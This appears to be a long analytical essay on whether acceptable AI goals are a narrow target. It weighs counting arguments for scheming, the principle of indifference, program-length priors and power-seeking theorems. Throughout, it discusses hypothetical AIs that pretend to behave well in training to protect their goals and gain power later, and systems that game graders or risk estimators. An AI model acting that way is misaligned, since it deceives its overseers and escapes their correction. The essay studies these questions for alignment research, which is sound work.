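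A commenter on the earlier post raised another difficulty. An AI that tries to maximise its learned picture of morality may seek out the places where the picture is wrong. A small error in a goal can then become a large error in the outcome. Suppose a civilisation divides its resources between happiness and diversity, in shares a and b that add up to 1, and that the true value is 4ab. The best split is half and half, with a value of 1. Consider two AIs that both care slightly more about happiness:

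- One maximises a^0.51 × b^0.49. It chooses shares of 0.51 and 0.49, and the true value is 0.9996.
- The other maximises 0.51a + 0.49b. It spends everything on happiness, and the true value is 0.

Both AIs value happiness and diversity in almost the right proportions, but the second will give up all diversity for a little more happiness. If it had the power to make only small changes near an even split, it would do hardly any harm. So to tell whether value is fragile, we have to know what kind of error the AI's values contain and how far it can push the world in the wrong direction, as well as how large the error is.

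For the same reason, Grace thinks a lot depends on whether an AI takes over suddenly. If AIs gain influence gradually and people can still modify or replace them, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors faster than the AIs gain power. Law and social pressure already restrain people and companies whose aims conflict with everyone else's, though Grace finds even the present situation fairly alarming.

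### Objections to comparing futures with the best one

Grace also suspects that, even if slightly wrong values became permanent, we might recognise the result as a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one people could have imagined after thousands of years of thought. Someone who wants billions of people to live happily would count that as success, whatever fraction of the maximum it was. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree there is nothing special about their 50% line. By their definition, moving from 10% to 20% is worth as much as moving from 45% to 55%, although only the second move crosses the line. The narrowness of the target therefore measures how rarely futures cross a line, not how much value they lose on average.

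The fraction can also change while the future it describes stays the same. Astronomers learned around the 1920s that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this discovery would have cut a common-sense utopia's share of the maximum to less than a billionth of its previous value, even though no life in it would have been worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the same discovery to argue against comparing moral theories on a scale that runs from extinction to the best feasible future. They consider it absurd that such news should make a linear theory almost irrelevant to our decisions. Their argument shows how much a fraction depends on its denominator, but it doesn't refute the use of fractions within a single theory.

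Some moral views don't yield fractions. The scale requires that, for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good, which Forethought calls "a very substantive assumption". Someone who can't rank a world of contemplative monks against a world of explorers, or who rejects the idea of impartial goodness, can't mark a 50% point on the scale. They can still ask how likely humanity is to survive, or how likely people are to live well by their own standards.

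Whether an outcome meets the strict standard also depends on whose values define the best future. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* imagines a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. Given far more power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient producers of pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might regard the other's ideal future as a radical loss. If so, a future controlled by other humans could fail the strict standard as badly as one controlled by an AI.

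Grace draws a more hopeful conclusion from human disagreement. Human values cover a region rather than a single point, and one person might reach different parts of it depending on how their reflection went. A future decided by an AI with values inside that region would be no worse, on average, than one decided by other people. Grace allows that you could still lose a great deal if you expected to control a share of the future yourself and your own ideal is vastly better by your lights than anyone else's. An AI could therefore be acceptable compared with what other humans would do but not compared with the best feasible future.

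### Why a narrow target may still be likely

*No Easy Eutopia* ends by cautioning that its conclusion doesn't make a great future unlikely, and its sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), expands on this. Aircraft and wings are tiny targets, like the Corolla and the rabbit, yet engineers aimed for aircraft and built them, and natural selection produced wings more than once without anyone aiming for them. The first essay's baseline deliberately excludes serious efforts to do what is best, so the sequel considers what happens when they are included.

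The essay gives reasons to doubt that most people will come to agree on what is best and want to bring it about. People agree today about health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose, but their aims may diverge once technology lets them pursue exactly what they want. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If there are objective moral truths, people might agree on them and still not care enough to act.

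Trade looks more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants to maximise total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get a future close to the best by their own standards. Such bargains are harder when both sides have linear views, because each wants all the galaxies. Threats are also a danger. If one group threatens to create suffering unless another meets its demands, carrying out even a few of these threats could cancel most of the future's value on views that weigh suffering heavily.

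The least likely route to a great future is one where nobody aims for it. Wings evolved without a designer because they helped animals reproduce. Similarly, a great future that nobody aimed for would need a link between what people want for themselves and what is best overall. Forethought sees some link, since people who pursue their own interests also produce knowledge and wealth, but doubts that it is strong enough. For example, people might have little selfish reason to create additional happy lives.

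These arguments partly changed MacAskill's mind. In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, then settled on 5–10%. These figures are average values, not probabilities of a mostly-great future. An average of 10% could mean a one-in-ten chance of a best feasible future and nothing of value otherwise, or the certainty of a future worth a tenth as much. Humanity would have a one-in-ten chance of meeting the 50% standard in the first case, but no chance in the second, even if everyone thought they were living well.

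## Does a small share of possible goals mean that a trained AI will probably miss?

Developers don't write goals into a modern AI. They train it by scoring its behaviour, and many different goals could earn the same good scores. People who expect AIs to turn out badly often argue from this:

1. Many goals would make an AI behave well in training.
2. Few of those goals are acceptable.
3. Nothing we know about training favours the acceptable ones.
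4. Training will therefore probably produce an AI with one of the others.

The counting argument about goals is that a trained AI will probably miss because few of the possible goals are acceptable. If 1,000 goals fit the training signal, ten of them are acceptable and all 1,000 are equally likely, the AI has a 1% chance of getting an acceptable one. But the premise that nothing we know favours any of these goals only describes our ignorance. To get from that to a forecast about the AI, we have to assume that the goals are all about equally likely.

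### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

The most closely studied version of this argument is about **scheming**, which means behaving well in training as a way of gaining power later. *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, analyses it. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible by the end of the century has a reason to please its trainers now, since they might otherwise change its goal. So does an AI that wants to cover Mars in statues. Almost any ambitious long-term goal could therefore lead to high scores, whereas an AI that isn't scheming needs a goal much closer to its task.

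On the strict version of the counting argument, there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so we should expect training to select a schemer, other things being equal. On the hazy version, there just seem to be "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves "substantive weight" unless somebody can explain why training would avoid them all. Carlsmith finds the hazy version more convincing, though he admits it is "not especially principled". He thinks some version of the counting argument underlies most of the other arguments for scheming that he knows.

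The general argument about goals applies even if the AI isn't pretending. Suppose an AI learns to tidy rooms in which clearing the floor is always the right thing to do. It might come to want clear floors, and in its first real house it might throw the chairs out of the window. A goal like this scores well in training only if pursuing it looks like tidying, which rules out nearly everything an AI could want. Schemers' goals don't have to meet this condition, so far more of them would score well. But the argument about schemers assumes more about the AI, which must understand that it is in training, care about what happens afterwards and expect good behaviour now to help it get what it wants later.

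Failure also means different things in the two arguments. The chair-thrower isn't a schemer, but few people would call its goal acceptable, so even a proof that AIs never scheme wouldn't refute the general argument.

### How many goals fit, and how many are acceptable?

Training covers a finite number of situations, so some goals will always agree on all of them and differ elsewhere. Counting those goals is harder, because it requires a rule for when two goals are different.

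The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this problem about frogs. A frog that snaps at flies might be aiming at flies or at small black dots. If nearly all the dots are flies, either aim feeds it equally well. Fodor concluded that natural selection couldn't favour one aim over the other, and took this as an objection to the theory. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, agree with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg that Fodor was wrong to assume the frog has one exact aim. If Rosenberg is right, "flies" and "black dots" may be two descriptions of the same frog. Counting them as two goals would then inflate the number of possible goals, as the useless dial inflated the count in the room with ten switches.

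The difference matters when the frog's surroundings change, for instance if somebody rolls lead shot past it. Belrose and Pope reply that training is easier than matching exact aims, because it only has to produce systems that behave well "in all scenarios they are likely to encounter". A reader of their essay objected that birth rates have fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. Natural selection favoured people who had children under past conditions, which have since changed.

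The number of acceptable goals therefore depends on the situations the AI will face. Almost all of the 1,000 goals might be acceptable if the AI keeps doing the work it did in training, but only ten might be if it runs an economy.

### The attack on indifference

Belrose and Pope mainly object to inferring equal probabilities from ignorance. They agree that the principle of indifference gives the right answers for coins and dice. But people make dice to land on each face a sixth of the time, and if coins weren't fair, people would toss something else. The principle's success with such objects is therefore no evidence that it holds in general.

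Even with dice, the principle works only if we apply it to the right possibilities. A tumbling die can turn to any angle, and if every final angle were equally likely, dice would hardly ever come to rest flat on a face. Belrose and Pope add that the same kind of counting would wrongly lead us to expect neural networks to memorise their training data without learning any general pattern.

In a debate on LessWrong in May 2026, another critic made a similar point using an analogy with maps. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator projection, and the apparent share of AIs with bad goals can also depend on how we reduce a complicated network to a point in a space of goals. As with Bertrand's random chord, "random" has no definite meaning here until we say how we sample. The critic still accepted that a count is some evidence, but thought we should give it less weight the further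 it is from how developers train AIs.

These objections defeat the strict version, which offers no reason for treating goals as equally likely, but they don't show that schemers are improbable. Belrose and Pope conclude that we should give the spontaneous emergence of scheming a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less, and a figure that low needs positive evidence that training avoids schemers. They briefly offer some, which concerns how networks learn rather than the philosophy of probability.

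### Are an AI's goals basic?

The philosopher Michael Huemer keeps the principle of indifference but restricts it to variables that are explanatorily basic. If X explains Y, the initial probabilities for Y must come from those for X. Suppose a worker turns a dial that sets the side length of the cubes a factory makes, and we know nothing about how the worker chooses. Under Huemer's rule, we can treat all the dial's settings as equally likely and work out the probabilities for volumes from there, but we can't start by treating all volumes as equally likely.

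This restriction could rescue the counting argument. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, we may assign equal probability to each possible goal but not to each possible behaviour. The argument that networks will memorise their data counts behaviours, so its failure would no longer discredit an argument that counts goals.

Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, but they argue that even if it were right, it wouldn't justify indifference over goals, because goals aren't basic. Belrose, who was head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, later called this "an argument in the alternative", meaning that it matters only to people who still accept some form of indifference.

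Belrose and Pope call the view they argue against "goal realism". Carlsmith describes one form of it, in which an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal the slot contains. If someone changes the goal, the engine immediately pursues the new one. Belrose and Pope prefer "goal reductionism", on which an AI learns a collection of habits that different contexts trigger, and a goal is just people's shorthand for the resulting behaviour.

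One of their reasons is that an engine able to serve any goal would be inefficient, because it would have to learn a great deal that is useless for the AI's actual goal. Training rewards good performance on particular tasks, so they expect it to produce more specialised machinery.

Belrose and Pope also argue that we may learn little about what a system will do from an explicit goal inside it. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to write many possible plans for an operation. A second program estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the hospital follows the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough plans to choose from, Belrose and Pope expect the hospital to end up with one whose risk the second program underestimates, such as a plan to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They don't expect a plot to blackmail the hospital into cancelling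 surgery, because such plots lack the features the program learned to associate with safe plans.

This is a good reason to doubt that an inner objective leads to scheming. But a hospital that never operates isn't acceptable either, so the same example supports the general worry that a trained system will miss its target.

Carlsmith replies that explicit goals plainly explain some human behaviour. People buy a flight to New York because they want to go there and can see that the flight will get them there. If AIs plan in this way, their goals are real enough for his purposes. If their goals are only summaries of habits, he agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis. The disagreement is narrower than the labels suggest, because Belrose says the essay wasn't meant to deny that "some AIs will be well-described as having goals".

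Huemer's rule seems to be a problem for the counting argument even if goal realism is true. If an AI has a goal slot, the network's starting values, its training data and the order in which it sees the data together explain which goal fills the slot. By Huemer's rule, we must then derive the probabilities of goals from the probabilities of these factors. Developers usually set the starting values with a random number generator, so we know their distribution and don't need a principle of indifference for them. But we don't know which goals training would produce from those starting values, and we can't find out by counting the possible goals.

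### Why Carlsmith still gives the count some weight

Carlsmith accepts that an unrestricted principle of indifference has many problems, but he thinks we still need some way to reason when we know very little. Suppose we know only that Bob ate at a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith would give a "hefty" probability to Bob having eaten Chinese food, and thinks it would be strange to be confident that he didn't. Similarly, if one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, we shouldn't give a particular resident a 1/2 probability of being guilty just because he either did it or didn't.

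Counting seems reasonable in both of these cases, even though no one designed them to be random. But the counts carry information. A city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants because many of its people like Chinese food, and Bob may well share their tastes. The townspeople are separate individuals, so we know what to count. By contrast, a goal counts as possible whether or not training tends to produce it, and there is no agreed way to separate one goal from another.

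Belrose and Pope object that a hazy argument would also have given substantial weight to the idea that networks only memorise. Carlsmith agrees, but doesn't think that view was unreasonable before the evidence came in. In his comparison, Bob's city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob spent an afternoon playing golf. Counting venues would have wrongly favoured a cinema, but that mistake hardly changes what we should think about his dinner.

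If we had seen Bob seek out Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants, we would have evidence that he prefers it. Likewise, networks' tendency to learn general patterns is evidence against scheming only if training favours some property that schemers lack. Carlsmith asks what that property could be. One candidate is behaving similarly in training and afterwards, but a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Another is simplicity, but some people think that simplicity favours schemers.

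An invented example shows how the hazy argument can work without a strict count. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training resembles an even draw from the 1,000 goals, which misses 99% of the time. Suppose there is a 90% chance that training favours acceptable goals strongly enough to miss only 5% of the time. The overall probability of a miss is

0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.144.

If only one goal in a billion were acceptable and the other numbers stayed the same, the probability of a miss would rise only to 0.145. Once the target is small, making it smaller barely changes the result. The result depends almost entirely on how likely training is to resemble an even draw, and on how likely training is to miss if it doesn't resemble one.

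A 14% chance of disaster would be ample reason for caution, which is all the hazy version is meant to show, but it wouldn't justify saying that we will probably miss. Carlsmith adds that good evidence about which goals training favours can quickly outweigh any count of possible goals, and that he would then be happy to focus less on counting arguments.

### Counting programs instead of behaviours

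Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, thinks Belrose and Pope's essay contains "a subtle but basic mathematical mistake". In his view, their comparison with memorising fails because it counts functions when it should count programs. A function here is a complete list of what a system would do with every possible input, and many different programs can compute the same function.

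Counting programs instead of functions can reverse the result. Suppose every program is 100 bits long and the training data are points on a straight line. A program that has learned the line needs 20 bits and the computer ignores the other 80, so 2^80 programs compute this same function. A program that memorises the points needs 60 bits to store them, and its other 40 bits determine what it does everywhere else. There are 2^40 of these programs, each computing a different function.

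| What we count | Learned the line | Memorised the points | Favoured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 2^40 | Memorising, by 2^40 to 1 |
| Programs | 2^80 | 2^40 | The line, by 2^40 to 1 |

If Hubinger is right, the argument about memorising fails because it counts the wrong things, namely functions, and its failure doesn't discredit counting arguments in general.

Assigning weights to programs of different lengths requires a further rule. Hubinger uses essentially the same one as Arbital, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit. He regards this as a form of indifference, because the weights arise from feeding a computer random bits, each equally likely to be zero or one. Critics reply that the rule is not indifferent because it strongly favors short programs.

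With this weighting, both the number of scheming programs and their complexity matter. Suppose a scheming program is 30 bits longer than an acceptable one, perhaps because it must also work out when to pretend. Each scheming program is then about a billion times less probable than the acceptable one. Scheming programs as a group would still be more probable if they outnumbered acceptable programs by more than about a billion to one.

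In an earlier talk, Hubinger compared AIs to religious figures to explain why he expects schemers to be numerous. An AI like Christ wants exactly what God wants, and there is essentially only one way to do that. An AI like Martin Luther follows the Bible, and there are several ways to point to a Bible. An AI like Blaise Pascal obeys God to serve some purpose of its own, and many different purposes could lead it to obey. Carlsmith is less convinced by arguments from simplicity. He thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires probably matters more than the simpler goals it allows.

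Belrose and Pope suspect that the appeal to simplicity is circular. If "simple" means "short in a language where likely things have short descriptions", calling schemers simple just means that they are likely. If it means something else, we need evidence that training tends to produce things that are simple in that sense. Belrose agrees that networks are biased towards functions that are simple in some sense, but "would be shocked" if that sense had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Training adjusts the parameters of one network of fixed size and structure, rather than searching through programs of every length.

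Hubinger grants much of this. He uses program length because it is easy to reason about, not for its accuracy as a model of neural networks, and he would be happy to count settings of a real network's parameters instead. But he says it is hard to connect those settings to something like deception, and he has looked more to experiments than to theory for an answer. Neither side in the exchange produced a count over parameters. Doing so would require estimating what share of the settings that score well belong to schemers, and then whether training reaches all the high-scoring settings equally easily.

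### Creationists, proteins and random minds

In 2026, Gyges extended the criticism from scheming to MIRI's whole case for expecting disaster, and compared that case to a creationist argument about proteins. Some creationists calculate that the chance of a working protein is one in 10^77 or one in 10^150 (256 or 498 bits), and conclude that evolution could never have found one.

Gyges replies, as Yudkowsky did about the rabbit, that the calculation leaves out natural selection. Gyges says the creationists treat a protein as if it had to arise in one step, when it can evolve through many small ones. The calculation also leaves out the similarity among working proteins. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% similar, so turning one into the other is far easier than making either from scratch.

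Gyges argues that AI development has the same two features. Developers choose what to train for, using data that mostly come from people, and each new system resembles earlier ones that they can study. On this view, the number of possible minds is irrelevant because developers don't choose from all of them.

The comparison is a good argument against any inference from size alone. But natural selection found working proteins because organisms with working proteins had more offspring. Training similarly finds AIs that score well, as both sides expect, but they disagree about whether such an AI will also have acceptable goals. A resemblance to existing systems doesn't settle this, because a new system can inherit their flaws too. Gyges acknowledges that careless developers could still cause a disaster, and rejects only the claim that disaster is nearly certain.

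### Do Yudkowsky and Soares assume a random draw?

Gyges says that MIRI's argument has always treated building an AI as drawing a mind at random, or effectively at random. The texts from 2008 and 2013 are weak evidence for this, since neither predicts anything about AIs that companies train. *AGI Ruin*, from 2022, mentions "unbounded degrees of freedom" in what an AI could want. Gyges considers that a better argument, but still a counting argument.

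Gyges cites the 2025 book's claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, and reads this as a technical phrase that makes sense only if we are comparing the sizes of a small set and a much larger one. But an outcome can also be very unlikely because a process reliably leads somewhere else, just as the driver heading home was very unlikely to end up at the airport.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes and then criticises a longer passage about training from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In that passage, Yudkowsky and Soares write that what developers intend will have no "simple, predictable relationship" to what the AI actually gets trained to do, which motives it develops, or how it acts on those motives once it has more power. Their claim does not require the AI to be drawn at random from all possible minds.

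Being unable to predict an AI's preferences doesn't imply that they will be bad, since an unpredictable process could have a good chance of producing something acceptable. To conclude that the AI is "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned", we also need a reason to think that nearly all the preferences training might produce are bad, and that step does involve counting.

The book's online supplement gives a reason of this kind when it discusses chatbots that act friendly. It says that "most possible goals" related to playing a friendly role would have bad results if an AI pursued them hard. This claim about the share of possible goals supports a forecast only if training doesn't favour the good ones. So Yudkowsky and Soares do count goals to fill a gap in their account of training, though they don't treat training as a random draw from all possible minds.

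Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would make us suspect a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office, because most possible goals related to sharing cookies aren't generous, and one of them is to poison everybody. This is a fair objection to relying only on the share of possible goals that are acceptable. But we trust co-workers because we have long experience of people, including people who could do harm and get away with it. Our experience of AIs is much shorter, and it includes no AI powerful enough to take over. The example shows that we need evidence about how often friendly behaviour has a bad motive, but it doesn't provide that evidence for AIs.

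### What training rewards

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that training can produce motives nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues think this analogy exaggerates the problem, because natural selection can change a brain only through the genome, which holds very little of the information in the brain and nothing the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think gradient descent is more like human learning, in which upbringing often has predictable results. If everyone around a child thinks lending money at interest is immoral, for example, the child will very probably come to agree.

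This is a reason to expect trained motives to be more predictable than evolved ones. It isn't conclusive, because children learn with the help of inherited drives, and an AI has no such drives unless training creates them. This dispute is about how training works and doesn't require counting possible goals.

Training can miss even a very large target if it rewards the wrong thing. Suppose 990 of 1,000 goals are acceptable, and the other ten are different versions of wanting to look right to the graders. If the graders sometimes prefer an answer that looks right to one that is right, an AI with one of those ten goals will score slightly higher than an AI with an acceptable goal. Enough training could then select one of those ten goals. We would expect this miss because the graders make predictable mistakes, and we could check for such mistakes by studying the graders.

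Carlsmith notes that Belrose and Pope's essay leaves out two arguments for scheming that depend on the path training takes. In one, an AI picks up a long-term goal because pursuing it happens to work well in training. Later, the AI understands its situation well enough to see that pretending would protect that goal. This argument needs a reason why training would produce long-term goals at all, and the large number of possible long-term goals isn't enough.

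In the other argument, an AI already understands that it is in training but doesn't yet have a goal that earns the highest score. Training then pushes it towards the nearest goal that does. If many goals can lead to scheming, one of them may be closer than the goal the developers intended. The more such goals there are, the nearer the closest one is likely to be, but their number makes no difference if they are all further away than the intended goal.

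## Can any claim of narrowness survive a change of measure?

Good outcomes can't be a small target under every measure, because some distribution puts all its weight on them. But they can be a small target under every measure in a large family, and the useful question is whether any such family includes the processes that produce real AIs.

### Measures that differ by a limited factor

Suppose two distributions, P and Q, never differ by more than a factor of K on any event E. Then P(E) is at most K times Q(E), and Q(E) is at most K times P(E). Taking logarithms gives a limit on how much the narrowness of a target can change:

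|log2(1/P(E)) − log2(1/Q(E))| ≤ log2 K.

If the list of outcomes is finite, checking the outcomes one at a time is enough, because the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes.

If K is a million, log2 K is about 20, so a target that is 1,000 bits narrow under P is between 980 and 1,020 bits narrow under Q, which makes no practical difference. But if a target is only 5 bits narrow under P, even a K of 16 means it could be anywhere from 1 bit narrow (a coin toss) to 9 bits narrow (1 chance in 512) under Q.

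This is weaker support than it seems for the view that good futures are an extremely narrow target, because a change that looks mild can have an enormous K. Suppose a room has 1,000 switches and is acceptable only if all of them are on. If every state is equally likely, the target is 1,000 bits narrow. If the switches are independent and each is on nine times in ten, it is 152 bits narrow. If each is on 999 times in 1,000, it is 1.4 bits narrow, and the room is acceptable more than a third of the time.

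Raising the chance of the right setting for a single switch from one in two to nine in ten changes no probability by more than a factor of 5. For 1,000 switches, K is 5^1000, which allows a change of 2,322 bits. People who call human values a narrow target often argue that many separate things have to go right. Each extra requirement adds bits, but it also increases the number of bits that a process favouring the right answer can remove.

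For a continuous quantity, there may be no finite K. In the cube factory, a target can be 10 bits narrow when the side length is spread evenly and 1,000 bits narrow when the hundredth power of the side length is spread evenly.

### Weighting goals by their shortest programs

Arbital's rule, which halves a goal's weight for each extra bit of program, approximates a **universal prior**. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, developed the idea in the 1960s. Imagine writing a computer program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. A particular 20-bit program turns up with a probability of 2^(-20), and a goal's weight is the total probability of all the programs that produce it. (No complete program may be the beginning of another, or the probabilities could add up to more than 1.)

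The weights depend only to a limited extent on the programming language. A program written in one language will run in another if we put an interpreter, a program that translates the first language into the second, in front of it. If the interpreter is c bits long, no description gets more than c bits longer, and no goal loses more than a factor of 2^c in weight. Apart from a small correction for programs that never produce a goal, the priors of the two languages therefore satisfy the bound above, with log2 K equal to the length of the longer interpreter.

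A universal prior also covers processes that look nothing like coin tossing. Suppose an L-bit program can imitate some process, using further coin tosses for whatever is random in it. The first L tosses spell out that program with probability 2^(-L). So if a target is N bits narrow under the universal prior, it is at least N − L bits narrow under the process. This holds for every process with a short enough description, which is about as close as anyone can get to a claim of narrowness that doesn't depend on the measure.

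The bound is weak for processes with long descriptions. A program that imitates the training of a large language model must include the training data, which can run to trillions of words, or some way to generate them. L could then be far larger than N, which would make the bound vacuous.

The constant c can also be as large as the length we want to measure. Suppose a full description of human values takes 1,000 bits in some language. We can invent a second language in which a program that starts with 0 outputs human values, and a program that starts with 1 runs the rest as a program in the first language. In the new language, human values take 1 bit, and everything else takes one bit more than before. This is consistent with the rule about interpreters, because an interpreter for the new language, written in the first, has to contain human values, so it is about 1,000 bits long.

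Nobody would choose that language unless they wanted a particular answer. Suppose we allow only languages that people designed for other purposes, and that an interpreter for any one of them can be written in any other in at most 10,000 bits. Switching between these languages would then change an estimate of a million bits for human values by at most 1%, but it could reduce an estimate of 5,000 bits almost to zero. To show that human values have a longer description than some rival goal in every one of these languages, we would need a gap of more than 20,000 bits, since a change of language can shorten one description and lengthen the other. We therefore need a rough estimate of how complex human values are, not just the claim that they are complex.

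Even a reliable description length would only put an upper limit on how narrow the acceptable set is. If the shortest acceptable goal takes 300 bits to describe, the set is at most 300 bits narrow, however many bits a complete account of human values would take. The shortest acceptable goal might also have a very short description in a language that already had words for people and what they want.

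Hubinger uses program length as a stand-in for what neural networks favour. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, rejects this as even weaker than counting functions, because functions at least have something to do with neural networks. This is a fair objection to using the universal prior as a forecast, since nobody has shown that training resembles it. It seems too harsh on the mathematics, though, because the prior does give a lower limit for every simple process.

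### Counting rearrangements of a goal

Another approach avoids choosing a distribution over goals. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli take a single goal, rearrange it in every possible way and count how many versions lead to a given result.

Their simplest example is from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and he brings about the one with the highest utility:

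| Death | Cherry | Apple | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Pac-Man survives in four of the six versions. The count would be the same for 10, 9 and 0, or for any other three different numbers, so we don't need to know which numbers are more likely.

Turner and Tadepalli call the full set of rearrangements an orbit. Their general theorem concerns two sets of outcomes, A and B. If every version of a goal that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and no two versions share any of these, then every orbit contains at least n times as many versions that lead to B as to A. In the Pac-Man example, A is death, B is survival and n is 2, because we can swap the utility of death with that of either fruit.

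The theorem doesn't require the agent to be rational. If Pac-Man always brought about the outcome with the lowest utility, he would still survive in four of the six versions. This is because there are two ways to survive and one way to die, not because he wants to live.

Pac-Man survives in four of the six versions. To conclude that he has a two-thirds chance of surviving, we have to assume that the versions are equally likely, which is the principle of indifference applied to rearrangements. A developer who wanted him to eat fruit would try to avoid the first two rows, while one who wanted him to die would aim for them, but the count would be four out of six either way.

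The result also depends on what we rearrange. If we list death by a red ghost, a blue ghost and a pink ghost as separate outcomes, there are five outcomes, and 72 of their 120 orderings put a death first. Turner and Tadepalli give a subtler example from another game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has five actions. Suppose every first action except climbing down a ladder is fatal. If we rearrange rewards attached to the actions, four out of five versions lead to the player's death. If we rearrange rewards attached to where the player ends up, the player survives in most versions, because a player who survives can end up in far more places.

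Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to make the second kind of rearrangement more relevant. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never gets out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so rearranging the rewards for different items can't make it leave. An algorithm that explores well will leave if the most valuable item is elsewhere. This is a good reason to think that the behaviour of capable AIs will depend on which goals we give them, but not that we will give them goals at random. Turner and Tadepalli don't claim to have proved that anyone will build a dangerous AI.

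Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the symmetry assumption explicit. He considers every distribution over utility functions that treats all rearrangements alike, rules out no region of possible utilities and gives complete indifference zero probability. Under any of these distributions, an agent choosing between two positions is more likely to choose the one that lets it bring about everything the other does and something more. He regards this as a "non-trivial grain of truth" in the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power.

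He also proves that symmetry leaves some choices undecided. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options:

- Rule out one outcome and get one of the other nine at random.
- Make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, so that it has a probability of 3/12 and they have 1/12 each.

An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should take the first option, which guarantees it a good outcome, rather than the second, which gives it an 11/12 chance. An agent that cares about only one outcome should take the second option, which raises its chance from 1/9 to 1/4. Some symmetric distributions consist almost entirely of agents that are easy to please, and others almost entirely of agents that are hard to please. The forecast behavior can therefore be nearly certain under one symmetric distribution and nearly impossible under another.

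Tarsney thinks the results are most informative about an agent with a good chance of gaining almost total power, since that much power would help it achieve nearly any goal. But he offers no argument that the goals of real AIs will be close to random.

### What random desires would lead an AI to do

Gallow uses a narrower family of distributions than Tarsney and gets more specific predictions. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and makes three assumptions about our beliefs. We don't expect Sia to like any possible world more than any other. For each world, we think she is as likely to like it a given amount more than average as the same amount less. And learning how much she likes one world doesn't change our beliefs about how much she likes the others.

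Under these assumptions, if Sia has two courses of action with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. But she may still be likely to gather resources. If nine of her ten plans begin with gathering resources, she could be equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair and still have a 90% chance of choosing one of those nine.

Gallow does find biases when there are three or more options, including one towards leaving less to chance. The expected utility of an action with very uncertain results is an average over many worlds, so it is usually middling. An action with predictable results is more often very good or very bad by Sia's standards, and she picks the best option available. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses the three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

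Another bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, or wait and be offered a different one each day until she takes one. She will probably wait on the first day, because she would take today's prize only if it were better than all the later ones. Pac-Man avoids the ghost for the same reason.

This bias can work against survival, as Gallow shows with Russian roulette. At each stage, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round that has a one-in-six chance of killing her and offers the same choice again if she lives. If the game is limited to ten rounds, there are 11 plans, and only one takes the safe option at the start. If Sia is equally likely to adopt any of them, she has a 10/11 chance of playing at least one round. Plans with more rounds also leave more to chance, so the two biases favour opposite choices. When a commenter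 asked which would be stronger in a particular decision, Gallow replied that he had no idea.

He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the idea that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe. Even if Sia were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, she might be unlikely to do either. Similarly, people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses 500,000,000.

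The least plausible of the three assumptions is that how much Sia values one world is unrelated to how much she values any other. Nearly any agent would like a world with 1,000 paperclips about as much as one with 1,001. If similar worlds have similar value, a long list of later options may contain only a few that differ in ways Sia cares about, so the number of options is a poor guide to what she'll do. Gallow's results don't settle what an AI with more realistic desires would do, but they show that "random goals lead to power-seeking" isn't true of random goals in general.

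### What is missing between the theorems and real AIs

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human control over AIs, still defends the earlier theorems on power. It describes power-seeking as "proven or measured" in the settings where proof and measurement are now possible, but stresses that the proofs cover *most* reward functions, not all, and rely on symmetry assumptions.

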